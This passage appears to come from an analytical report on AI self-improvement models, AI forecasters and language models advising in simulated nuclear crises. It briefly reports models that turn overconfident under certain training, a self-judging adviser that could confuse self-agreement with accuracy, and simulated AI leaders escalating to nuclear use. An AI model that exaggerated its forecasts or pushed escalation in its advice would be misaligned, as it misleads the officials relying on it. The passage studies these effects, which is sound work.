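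But researchers have had little reason to look for algorithms that suit fixed computing power, because their budgets kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a permanent limit on computing power might lead them, or AI systems, to find methods that make better use of small training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also distinguishes what drove past gains in pretraining from what software could achieve in future with fixed computing power. The experiments are strong evidence about the past, but they do not rule out an explosion.

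### Better algorithms or better data?

Some progress credited to algorithms may come from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain, and that data accounts for much of it. He presents this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence.

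A small experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports him. It compared the effect of newer model designs, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with the effect of newer data. The oldest dataset was a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and the newest was a far larger one from across the web, with much more sophisticated filtering. On what the article itself calls a naive reading, the result suggests that better data drove most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that different assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

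Whether data weakens the loop depends on who can produce it. If AI systems can filter web pages and design good training exercises, better AI leads to better data, and the loop continues. If progress requires records of how people do thousands of different jobs, somebody has to collect them, and the pace of collection limits the loop from outside. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering probably gave a one-time boost, but that AI could help make more of the data for later stages of training.

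Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but would not stop progress from accelerating. It responds to the objection that AI would need millions of examples from every job, which could take years or decades to gather. The argument is more convincing for AI research, where a system can generate an experiment and see the result, than for work whose results arrive slowly.

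### Why algorithms could accelerate without better advice

So far, C has stood for every kind of capability. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the feedback loop can accelerate even if broad capabilities don't.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on transfer, the percentage by which they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If transfer stays constant, they accelerate whenever algorithms do. If transfer changes as algorithms improve, the condition gains an extra term:

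total elasticity of the research loop + elasticity of transfer with respect to A > 1

Economists call the extra term a superelasticity, because it is the elasticity of an elasticity. Suppose the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, and each 1% rise in A reduces transfer by 0.4%. Algorithmic progress accelerates because 1.2 is above 1, but growth in broad capabilities slows because 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below 1. When A rises by 10%, its growth rate rises by about 2%, but transfer falls by about 4%, so the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 2%.

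If this continued, broad capabilities would eventually almost stop growing. Suppose transfer starts at 0.5, so that 1% better algorithms at first raise broad capabilities by 0.5%. If transfer then fell as in the example, broad capabilities could never exceed about 3.5 times their starting level, however efficient the algorithms became. This is a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

Constant transfer could still produce disappointing gains if it were low. With transfer of 0.1, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise broad capabilities by only about 7%. Broad capabilities would accelerate along with the algorithms, but so slowly at first that people might not notice for a long time.

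Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss advisory AI, so this report extends their model to cover it. Strategic advice seems to belong mostly among the broad capabilities, since a better grain adviser, for example, doesn't speed up AI research. The exception is advice on what to research next, which would strengthen the research loop directly.

Transfer to advice could well fall as algorithms improve. An early gain might help the ministry's adviser read reports more carefully, avoid arithmetic mistakes and compare more options. Once it did all that well, further progress might depend on knowing how traders and farmers respond to a larger reserve, which faster training wouldn't reveal. But transfer could also rise. Cunningham and colleagues mention that narrow research systems might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms would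 greatly help an adviser with only a few dozen past harvests to learn from.

Their best guess is that the superelasticity for general capability is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen steadily as training compute has grown. This is somewhat reassuring about the abilities that benchmarks cover, but most benchmarks have checkable answers. Estimating the superelasticity for advice would require a way to score advice consistently across model generations.

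## Two further models: delay, rising difficulty and work per improvement

The economic model's threshold doesn't depend on how long a better AI system takes to speed up the research that follows it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, adds that delay. It also separates the help AI could give to research from the help that reaches the next system.

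### The criticality model

Burtsev describes AI development with four quantities:

- the recursive gain *a*, or how strongly a small rise in AI capability could raise later research productivity;
- the operational closure *χ*, or the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment;
- the delay *τ* before the gain returns as more productive research;
- the hardness of the frontier *σ*, or how quickly research productivity falls as capability advances.

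Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if

R = χa / σ > 1

If *a* is 3, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 1, then R is 1.5 and gains grow. If only 30% of the gain survived, R would be 0.9 and gains would fade. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so an R above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Gains can still compound at a somewhat lower R.

A laboratory can have high closure without full automation if its staff quickly check and adopt good AI work. An automated laboratory has low closure if its results keep failing tests. A gain can also get lost when a method is scaled up, as happened when the Anthropic agents recovered 97% of a performance gap with a method that didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

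### How delay slows the loop

Suppose a discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Harder problems wear the lead away, while better AI extends it after a delay. Burtsev's formula for the lead's growth rate, λ, is

λ + vσ = vχa × e^(−λτ)

where *v* is the current pace of progress. If *v* is 1 and the other values are those that gave an R of 1.5, the lead grows as follows:

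| Delay | Growth rate of the lead per year | Time for the lead to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 29% | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 21% | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 14% | 5.0 years |

R is 1.5 in every row, so the delay slows the growth without reversing it. Adding researchers and chips can shorten the doubling time only to a limit. With a one-year delay, making research ten times as fast cuts the doubling time from 3.3 years to 1.9, but no research speed can bring it below 1.7. If the ministry had to wait three harvests to find out whether a new grain adviser was better, the lead would take at least about five years to double.

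In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that delay also rules out the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had imagined AI researchers who double the speed of their own computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so reach infinite speed after four years. This works only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a month, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it remains finite.

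### Fast progress on either side of the threshold

Burtsev simulated feedback at several strengths, with a half-year delay. He placed artificial general intelligence halfway to the limit of current methods, and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

| Recursive gain | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
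| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These results show that whether R reaches 1 is a poor guide to speed. With a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a gain of 3, R peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again well before general intelligence arrives, but the wait for superintelligence shrinks by almost three quarters. The results aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain, the closure or the hardness.

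R always falls eventually because research gets harder as capability approaches the limit. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another burst.

Feedback can also run between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own and benefit from each other's improvements with a strength of 0.4. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Whether improvement accelerates can therefore depend on whether we consider one laboratory or the whole industry.

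### Less work for a comparable improvement

A successor passes Sunehag's test for self-improvement if it needs less work than its producer to make a comparable further improvement. Both systems must get the same information, because a hint can save a great deal of work.

In one of his examples, a program looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. It sorts entries as it searches and keeps the sorted groups, so later searches take less work. If someone undoes the first sorting step of a round, the next round takes as much work as that one did, which shows that the program's own earlier sorting reduced the work.

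The result of the test depends on what counts as a comparable improvement. The earlier index starts at 100 and gains 10, 10.5 and 11 points from equal resources. If a comparable improvement means 10 points, every successor passes, because each needs slightly less work than the one before to gain them. If it means 10%, every successor fails, because the same resources raise the index by only 9.5% and then 9.1%. Burtsev's threshold corresponds to the percentage version.

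### Faster progress from more work

Progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work. Suppose a laboratory's staff can do 100 hours of research a day, its chips can run for 10,000 chip-hours a day, and both can work at the same time. Two successive improvements of comparable size might look like this:

| Improvement | Human work | Machine work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 hours | 100,000 chip-hours | 40 days |
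| Second | 1,000 hours | 200,000 chip-hours | 20 days |

The second improvement takes half as long because staff time had been the bottleneck. It passes Sunehag's test if we count staff hours but fails if we count chip-hours. If a staff hour costs $100 and a chip-hour costs $3, each improvement costs $700,000, so the two tie if we count money.

The second system might not be better at research even though it needed fewer staff hours, because the first system might also have needed only 1,000 staff hours if it had used 200,000 chip-hours. Sunehag therefore compares human work under the same limit on machine work, and machine work under the same limit on human work.

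Running many agents in parallel also saves time but takes more total work. Sunehag cites an estimate that, to reach the same score on a security benchmark, four agents used about twice as many tokens (pieces of text) in total as one agent, and sixteen used about four times as many. If the agents shared the work evenly and each ran as fast as the single agent, four would finish in about half the time and sixteen in about a quarter.

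### Where the system ends

The result also depends on whose work counts. Suppose outside specialists spent 3,500 hours writing training tasks for the second improvement. The laboratory's staff hours would still have fallen by 3,000, but total human work would have risen from 4,000 hours to 4,500. This kind of outside work is common. Scale AI, which supplies training data, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved practice environments for AI systems.

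A wider boundary includes outsiders' work, which can make Sunehag's test harder to pass. It also includes feedback between laboratories, which makes Burtsev's threshold easier to reach. A comparison between generations is fair only if the boundary stays the same for both.

For the ministry's adviser, the system should include the officials who use it. A new version that drafts ten times as many plans with the same amount of computing is less efficient than it seems, because officials have to spend hours choosing between them.

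### Capability as a single number

Both models need a measure of the size of an improvement. Burtsev takes a fixed set of research tasks and averages, on a logarithmic scale, how far the cost of doing each one to a given standard has fallen. Capability rises by 0.69 if the cost of every task halves, or if the cost of half the tasks falls to a quarter and the rest don't change. A laboratory whose agents got much better at coding and no better at choosing experiments could therefore have the same score as one whose agents improved at both. Burtsev accepts that this is a local measure of research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence.

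Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking wouldn't determine the size of the gaps between them. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of their underlying strength. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a given opponent grow tenfold each decade.

Some modellers track efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers the same chips can run, so that they don't have to measure intelligence. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, although he thinks it may give a lower bound on what could happen. Chalmers also avoids a single measure of intelligence by separating a self-amplifying ability from the abilities people care about, but someone still has to measure each of them.

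Whether an adviser's gains compound can depend on the unit used to measure them. Suppose three successive harvest forecasters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Each new version makes 10 more correct forecasts per hundred, which is repeated improvement in that unit. But the odds of being right rise from 1.5 to 2.3 to 4, which is compounding with a rising growth rate.

Advice on how much grain to store has no success rate. Officials could say which of two recommendations they preferred, and enough of these choices would rank the advisers by how well they please officials. But the ranking alone wouldn't show whether the latest gain was larger than the one before. Measuring efficiency wouldn't solve this either, because a thousand copies of a mediocre adviser could examine more plans but would all share the same mistaken ideas about how grain traders behave.

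### Does more intelligence bring more skill at design?

Chalmers assumes that design skill rises in proportion to intelligence, and he supports this mainly with the contrast between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It can't show that the relationship would hold over many generations of machines. He also thinks Chalmers's use of the example confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

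The assumption in Chalmers's argument only has to hold for one suitable type of system and for a limited number of generations. If each generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. He adds that even if returns diminish, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

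These replies make the claim more modest but give no evidence that proportionality would last for 49 generations. A better defence is to replace the assumption with something researchers can measure, as the newer models do. Burtsev's recursive gain can take any value, and Sunehag's test is whether the next improvement takes less work.

Similarly, a more intelligent system isn't necessarily a wiser adviser. Extra speed would also help less than Chalmers hopes, because an adviser that ran a hundred times faster could consider more plans before the harvest but couldn't make the harvest come any sooner.

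### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, partly because rapid growth often slows down. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

The history of human population also gives defenders some support. Ord describes research by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size over the past million years. So accelerating growth can last for a very long time, even if it eventually stops.

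Good evidence supports Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its regular doublings only by spending far more on research. But the newer models already include this effect, which Burtsev's *σ* measures, and progress can still accelerate in them.

Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad notes that some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that energy and money also limit how far chips can improve. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to them. In Burtsev's simulations, any acceleration ends before capability reaches the limit, but with the strongest feedback it continues past superintelligence.

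Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains. Ord's point about Elo weakens the chess example, because a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. But it doesn't affect the weather example, and the grain adviser depends on weather forecasts.

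*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring rapid changes that matter for safety. This seems right, because most of Thorstad's arguments count against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. A loop could accelerate for a few cycles without growth on that scale, and those cycles could greatly improve an adviser if the gains transferred to its advice.

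The objection that matters most for advice is Thorstad's argument that a single bottleneck, a step that can't be made faster, is enough to slow the whole self-improvement loop. Better AI might speed up one step of AI research after another, but for an adviser, the hardest step to speed up is finding out whether the advice was good.

Letting the adviser judge its own successors would remove the wait, but the evaluator itself would then have to improve. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes this as the difficult case for self-improvement, because a system may mistake agreement with itself for being right. If the grain adviser chose its successors using its own theory of prices, each version might agree more closely with the last while all of them underestimated how much grain traders hoard before a shortage.

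## AI forecasters: advice that can be scored

Forecasts can be scored against outcomes, without relying on the adviser's judgement of its own work. If the ministry's adviser gives a 70% chance that a district's harvest will fall short, the forecast can be scored against the harvest figures within months, and the score won't depend on how persuasive the reasoning was. No other part of advice can be checked so cleanly. For example, the harvest figures can't settle whether the ministry should have stored more grain.

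Companies already sell AI forecasts as advice. One of them, the British start-up Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

### The Brier score

The most common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

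Suppose the evidence really supports a 70% chance of a poor harvest. The adviser could report that figure or a different one:

| Reported chance | Score if the harvest is poor | Score if it isn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and developers can use one to reward a model for its score without encouraging it to exaggerate. But the honest forecast is best only on average, and on any one question the 90% forecast has a 70% chance of scoring better.

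### Learning from its own forecasts

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two small language models on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, a model read a summary of the news and wrote two lines of reasoning that ended in different probabilities. Once the outcome was known, the researchers ranked the two lines of reasoning by how close their probabilities were to it. If the event didn't happen, for example, a 4% forecast ranked above an 8% one. They then trained each model to prefer the higher-ranked reasoning.

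The training set had about 9,400 usable pairs. The researchers tested the models on 2,300 later questions and trained control versions on the same pairs with randomly shuffled rankings.

| Model | Original | Random rankings | Real rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

These improvements of 7% to 10% were enough to match the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. About a third of Phi-4's gain also appeared when the rankings were random. The researchers suspect that this part came from what Phi-4 learned from the news articles, since its knowledge ended earlier.

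The method ranks forecasts by their closeness to the outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If the evidence supports 70%, a 90% forecast ranks above a 70% one 70% of the time, so the training favours exaggeration. The results fit this pattern. DeepSeek's share of very accurate forecasts rose from 23% to 33%, but its share of badly wrong ones also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Greater confidence helped overall, presumably because the original model was too cautious, but more rounds of the same training might have made it overconfident.

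The paper describes only one round. Training went over the same pairs several times, and the gains levelled off after four or five passes. The improved models never produced new pairs for another round, so the experiment didn't test whether the gains compound.

### Reinforcement learning on resolved questions

Later projects mostly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model directly for the score of each forecast. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that a model with 14 billion parameters matched or beat OpenAI's o1. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), that project used more than 110,000 resolved events, but its model only read information others had collected and didn't learn to search for its own. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%, and the model overtook one seven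 times its size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a way to generate training questions from daily news, so developers don't have to rely on betting sites.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, got more training out of each outcome by having their agent forecast the same event from successive dates. At each date, the agent could search only news published up to that date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, almost level with the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6. (These scores are higher because they add up the errors over every possible answer.) With one date per event, the score fell only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

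Most of the improvement came from better use of evidence. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Giving a model the articles that the trained agent had found, instead of those the original had found, improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. The trained agent was still well behind the crowd. On average, it gave the actual outcome only about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

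Ye and colleagues also found that a standard step in the training algorithm, which rescales rewards within each group of attempts, can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. In their tests, the step made the model overconfident while its accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### More than one round

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, went further and ran several rounds. Their system, EvoForesight, writes questions from each day's news, forecasts the answers, and turns its experience into written lessons for later forecasts. It can also retrain the model and write harder questions aimed at its weaknesses. The test of the written lessons lasted three rounds:

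| Round | Past forecasts to learn from | Brier score | Gain in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.135 | – |
| 1 | 88 | 0.128 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 186 | 0.123 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 262 | 0.122 | 0.001 |

The gains don't compound by the definition used here, although Chen and colleagues say they do. Each round added less than the one before, even though the second had slightly more new forecasts to learn from than the first. Retraining a model over two rounds gave the same pattern, with gains of 0.015 and then 0.006. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to later lessons covering rarer topics, which seldom came up in the test. That is plausible, since the number of subject areas covered almost tripled, and a broader test might show larger gains. Even then, showing compounding would take a direct comparison of improvers.

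Reflection alone may not achieve even this much. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia asked nine models to analyse their forecasting results and rewrite their own prompts, and found that this didn't improve their forecasts.

### How good AI forecasters are

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting contest had hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

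Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals:

| Round | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
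| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the outcome a probability about 22% higher, such as 61% when the bots gave it 50%. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). The best individual professionals may still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot.

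The Forecasting Research Institute runs another benchmark, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 it announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters, although it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the 2024 baseline and adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, while teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because the professionals took part at the same time as the bots and could discuss the questions.

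Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Some AI forecasters do seem to predict better than the market, as one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in the site's history, and it partly reflects who gets noticed. Copying would matter a great deal to the ministry, because there is no betting market on harvests in its districts and so no prices to copy.

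### Better base models or better training?

Nobody has measured how much of the rise came from each source. That would require running 2025's forecasting programs with 2026's base models, and 2026's programs with 2025's base models. The available evidence suggests that most of the rise came from better base models.

Hindustan Times attributes much of the progress to the huge sums a few companies have spent scaling up language models. The best forecasting systems add their own techniques, such as having models from different companies debate the answer, or buying data that general models can't easily get. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these specialized systems. If that lead stays at six months, specialization gives a one-time advantage, and the rate of further improvement depends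 on the base models.

However, scaffolds have become more important. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run different models with much the same simple prompt. The best bot came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, replacing a simple agent with EvoForesight improved the Brier score by 0.008 to 0.024, depending on the base model. Switching between four leading base models changed the simple agent's score by at most 0.015. These models were all fairly recent, so the comparison doesn't show how much base models had improved since 2025.

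Training on outcomes has clearly helped small models catch up with larger ones. There is much less evidence that it explains the best systems' results. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, mainly combines several models with a careful search for information, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

General progress in AI seems to have improved forecasting a great deal, even without a self-improvement loop for forecasting, which is encouraging for advisory systems. But the evidence mostly concerns questions that resolve within weeks or months.

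### Four rounds a year

A coding agent whose tests take an hour can get 8,760 rounds of feedback in a year, while a forecaster that has to wait three months to learn the outcomes can get only four. If each round removed 5% of the remaining error, the forecaster would take a year to remove about 19% of its error, and the coding agent would take four hours.

Asking a thousand questions at once makes each round more informative, but it doesn't add rounds. The forecaster could also ask new questions every day. After the first three months, answers would arrive daily, but each would concern a forecast made by a three-month-old version of the system.

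Developers have two ways to shorten the wait. EvoForesight asks about events that resolve the next day, which allows up to 365 rounds a year. Such short-term questions may teach a model to handle evidence carefully, but they can't show whether the model understands processes that take years, such as farmers switching crops in response to a larger reserve.

The other way is to replay the past. Developers give the latest version only the news available on some earlier date and have it forecast events whose outcomes they already know. They can repeat this as often as their computers allow. But repeating it doesn't produce new outcomes any faster, and a loop that keeps using the same questions to select changes will start to pick ones that scored well by luck, as happens with agents that rewrite their own code.

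Replays also leak answers. A search engine may return an article written after the event, and a recent base model may have been trained on text that reports the outcome. EvoForesight deals with the first problem by saving the evidence while a question is still open. The second is harder to avoid, because each new base model is trained on text that covers more of the past. Even a model that wasn't trained on the outcomes can have an advantage. The forecasting company FutureSearch warns that Claude Opus 5 may search more effectively in the company's tests because it was trained on news from just before the test dates.

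This makes long-range questions especially hard to use. If a model's knowledge ends in December 2025, it can make its first fair three-month forecast in January 2026, and the answer arrives in April. The answer to a fair five-year forecast arrives in 2031, by which time developers will probably have replaced the model many times. According to Astral Codex Ten, the one study of forecasts over 25 years covers only human forecasters.

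### Rare and unpredictable events

The events that matter most to an adviser are often rare, and the Brier score is poor at distinguishing good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose the true chance that a major exporter bans grain sales in a given year is 5%. An adviser that forecasts 1% underestimates the danger fivefold, but its expected score is only 0.0016 worse than that of one that forecasts 5%. The ministry would need about 900 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With ten exporters, that would take 90 years, even if bans in different countries were independent.

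Some events can't be predicted well from any available data. If the best possible forecast is 60%, no amount of training can bring the expected score below 0.24. In the EvoForesight tests, 23 combinations of agent and base model chose the right answer between 69.5% and 73.8% of the time. They may have been close to the limit for those questions, or they may all have missed the same information, and a plateau in scores isn't enough to tell which.

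Forecasters also struggle when the future stops resembling the past, because they usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Astral Codex Ten notes that this has repeatedly led both people and AI systems to underestimate progress in AI. In summer 2026, for example, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, since 5% events do happen, but the errors have mostly been in the same direction. An adviser on AI policy could therefore have an excellent overall record and still be unreliable about AI progress.

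### What would happen if the ministry took the advice

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that the real challenge may be how to use accurate forecasts. The ministry wants to know whether a larger reserve would prevent a shortage, and a forecast of how likely a shortage is doesn't answer that question.

The ministry could ask for a conditional forecast, such as how likely a shortage is if it enlarges the reserve. An Astral Codex Ten post reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the post think the systems are still behind superforecasters on such questions, but expect gradual improvement.

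Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose officials fear a bad harvest in half of all years. They enlarge the reserve in 80% of those years and in 20% of the others. The chance of a shortage is:

| | Larger reserve | Usual reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Officials fear a bad harvest | 30% | 40% |
| Officials don't | 5% | 10% |
| All years together | 25% | 16% |

The larger reserve reduces the risk of a shortage in both kinds of year. But shortages follow larger reserves more often, because officials enlarge the reserve when a shortage is already more likely. A forecaster that doesn't know what the officials fear gets its best Brier score by forecasting a 25% chance of shortage with the larger reserve and 16% with the usual one. If the ministry read the difference as the effect of its policy, it would keep the reserve at its usual size.

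The remedy is to include every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast one by one but manageable for an AI system. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works. The remedy helps only if somebody has thought of the right factors.

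Scoring becomes harder too. If the ministry considers four policies and chooses one, only the forecast for that policy gets a score. Ordinary forecasts are also hard to score, because advice can change the outcome. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance of a shortage, and the ministry responds to the warning by importing grain, which prevents the shortage. The adviser then gets a poor score of 0.64, and training on that result would teach it to give weaker warnings.

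The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to see what the decision caused. The test could show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones, although the real world is harder to forecast than a game. The ministry could choose at random which districts get larger reserves and compare the results, but it would get only one round of feedback per harvest.

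## AI strategic advice in crisis simulations and in business

Most tests of strategic advice use settings where results arrive sooner than they do in farming. In a simulated crisis, a program calculates the outcome of each move within seconds. Small businesses and crowdfunding campaigns take weeks or months to produce results, but those results are real.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

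Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a random accident built into the game escalated a less extreme choice.

Deadlines changed the results completely. These are the games each model won against the other two:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
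|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than nuclear posturing, and its opponents learned to exploit its restraint. When there was a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safe, perhaps too cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

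Win rates among the three models are a poor measure of progress, because every win is another model's loss. If all three became much better strategists, they would still win half their games on average. To compare generations, researchers would have to play new models against the same opponents that earlier models faced.

### How much the game itself explains

Payne's scoring rules favour escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins the game. A leader who offers talks while the other side mobilizes therefore loses territory, whatever a real opponent would have done. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so some of their aggression may have been a sensible response to the rules.

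*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a later war game that supports this explanation. Two nuclear powers faced a crisis over a disputed border, and the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

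League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the format of the moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. But the result is consistent with the effect of Payne's deadlines, which also made restraint look like defeat. A minister who asks how to win by June may get much more aggressive advice than one who asks what to do.

Evidence that a war game's design affects its outcome predates tests of today's language models. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, cites a 2021 study in which heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

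### Asking models for a recommendation

Whereas Payne had models act as leaders, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models recommended a course of action from a fixed list. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

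In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Payne's much higher figure of 95% counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of 31-decision games would include it at least once. Repeated decisions could therefore account for a good part of the difference.

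The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. A minister who asked the same question again could get the opposite advice. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency alone doesn't make advice good.

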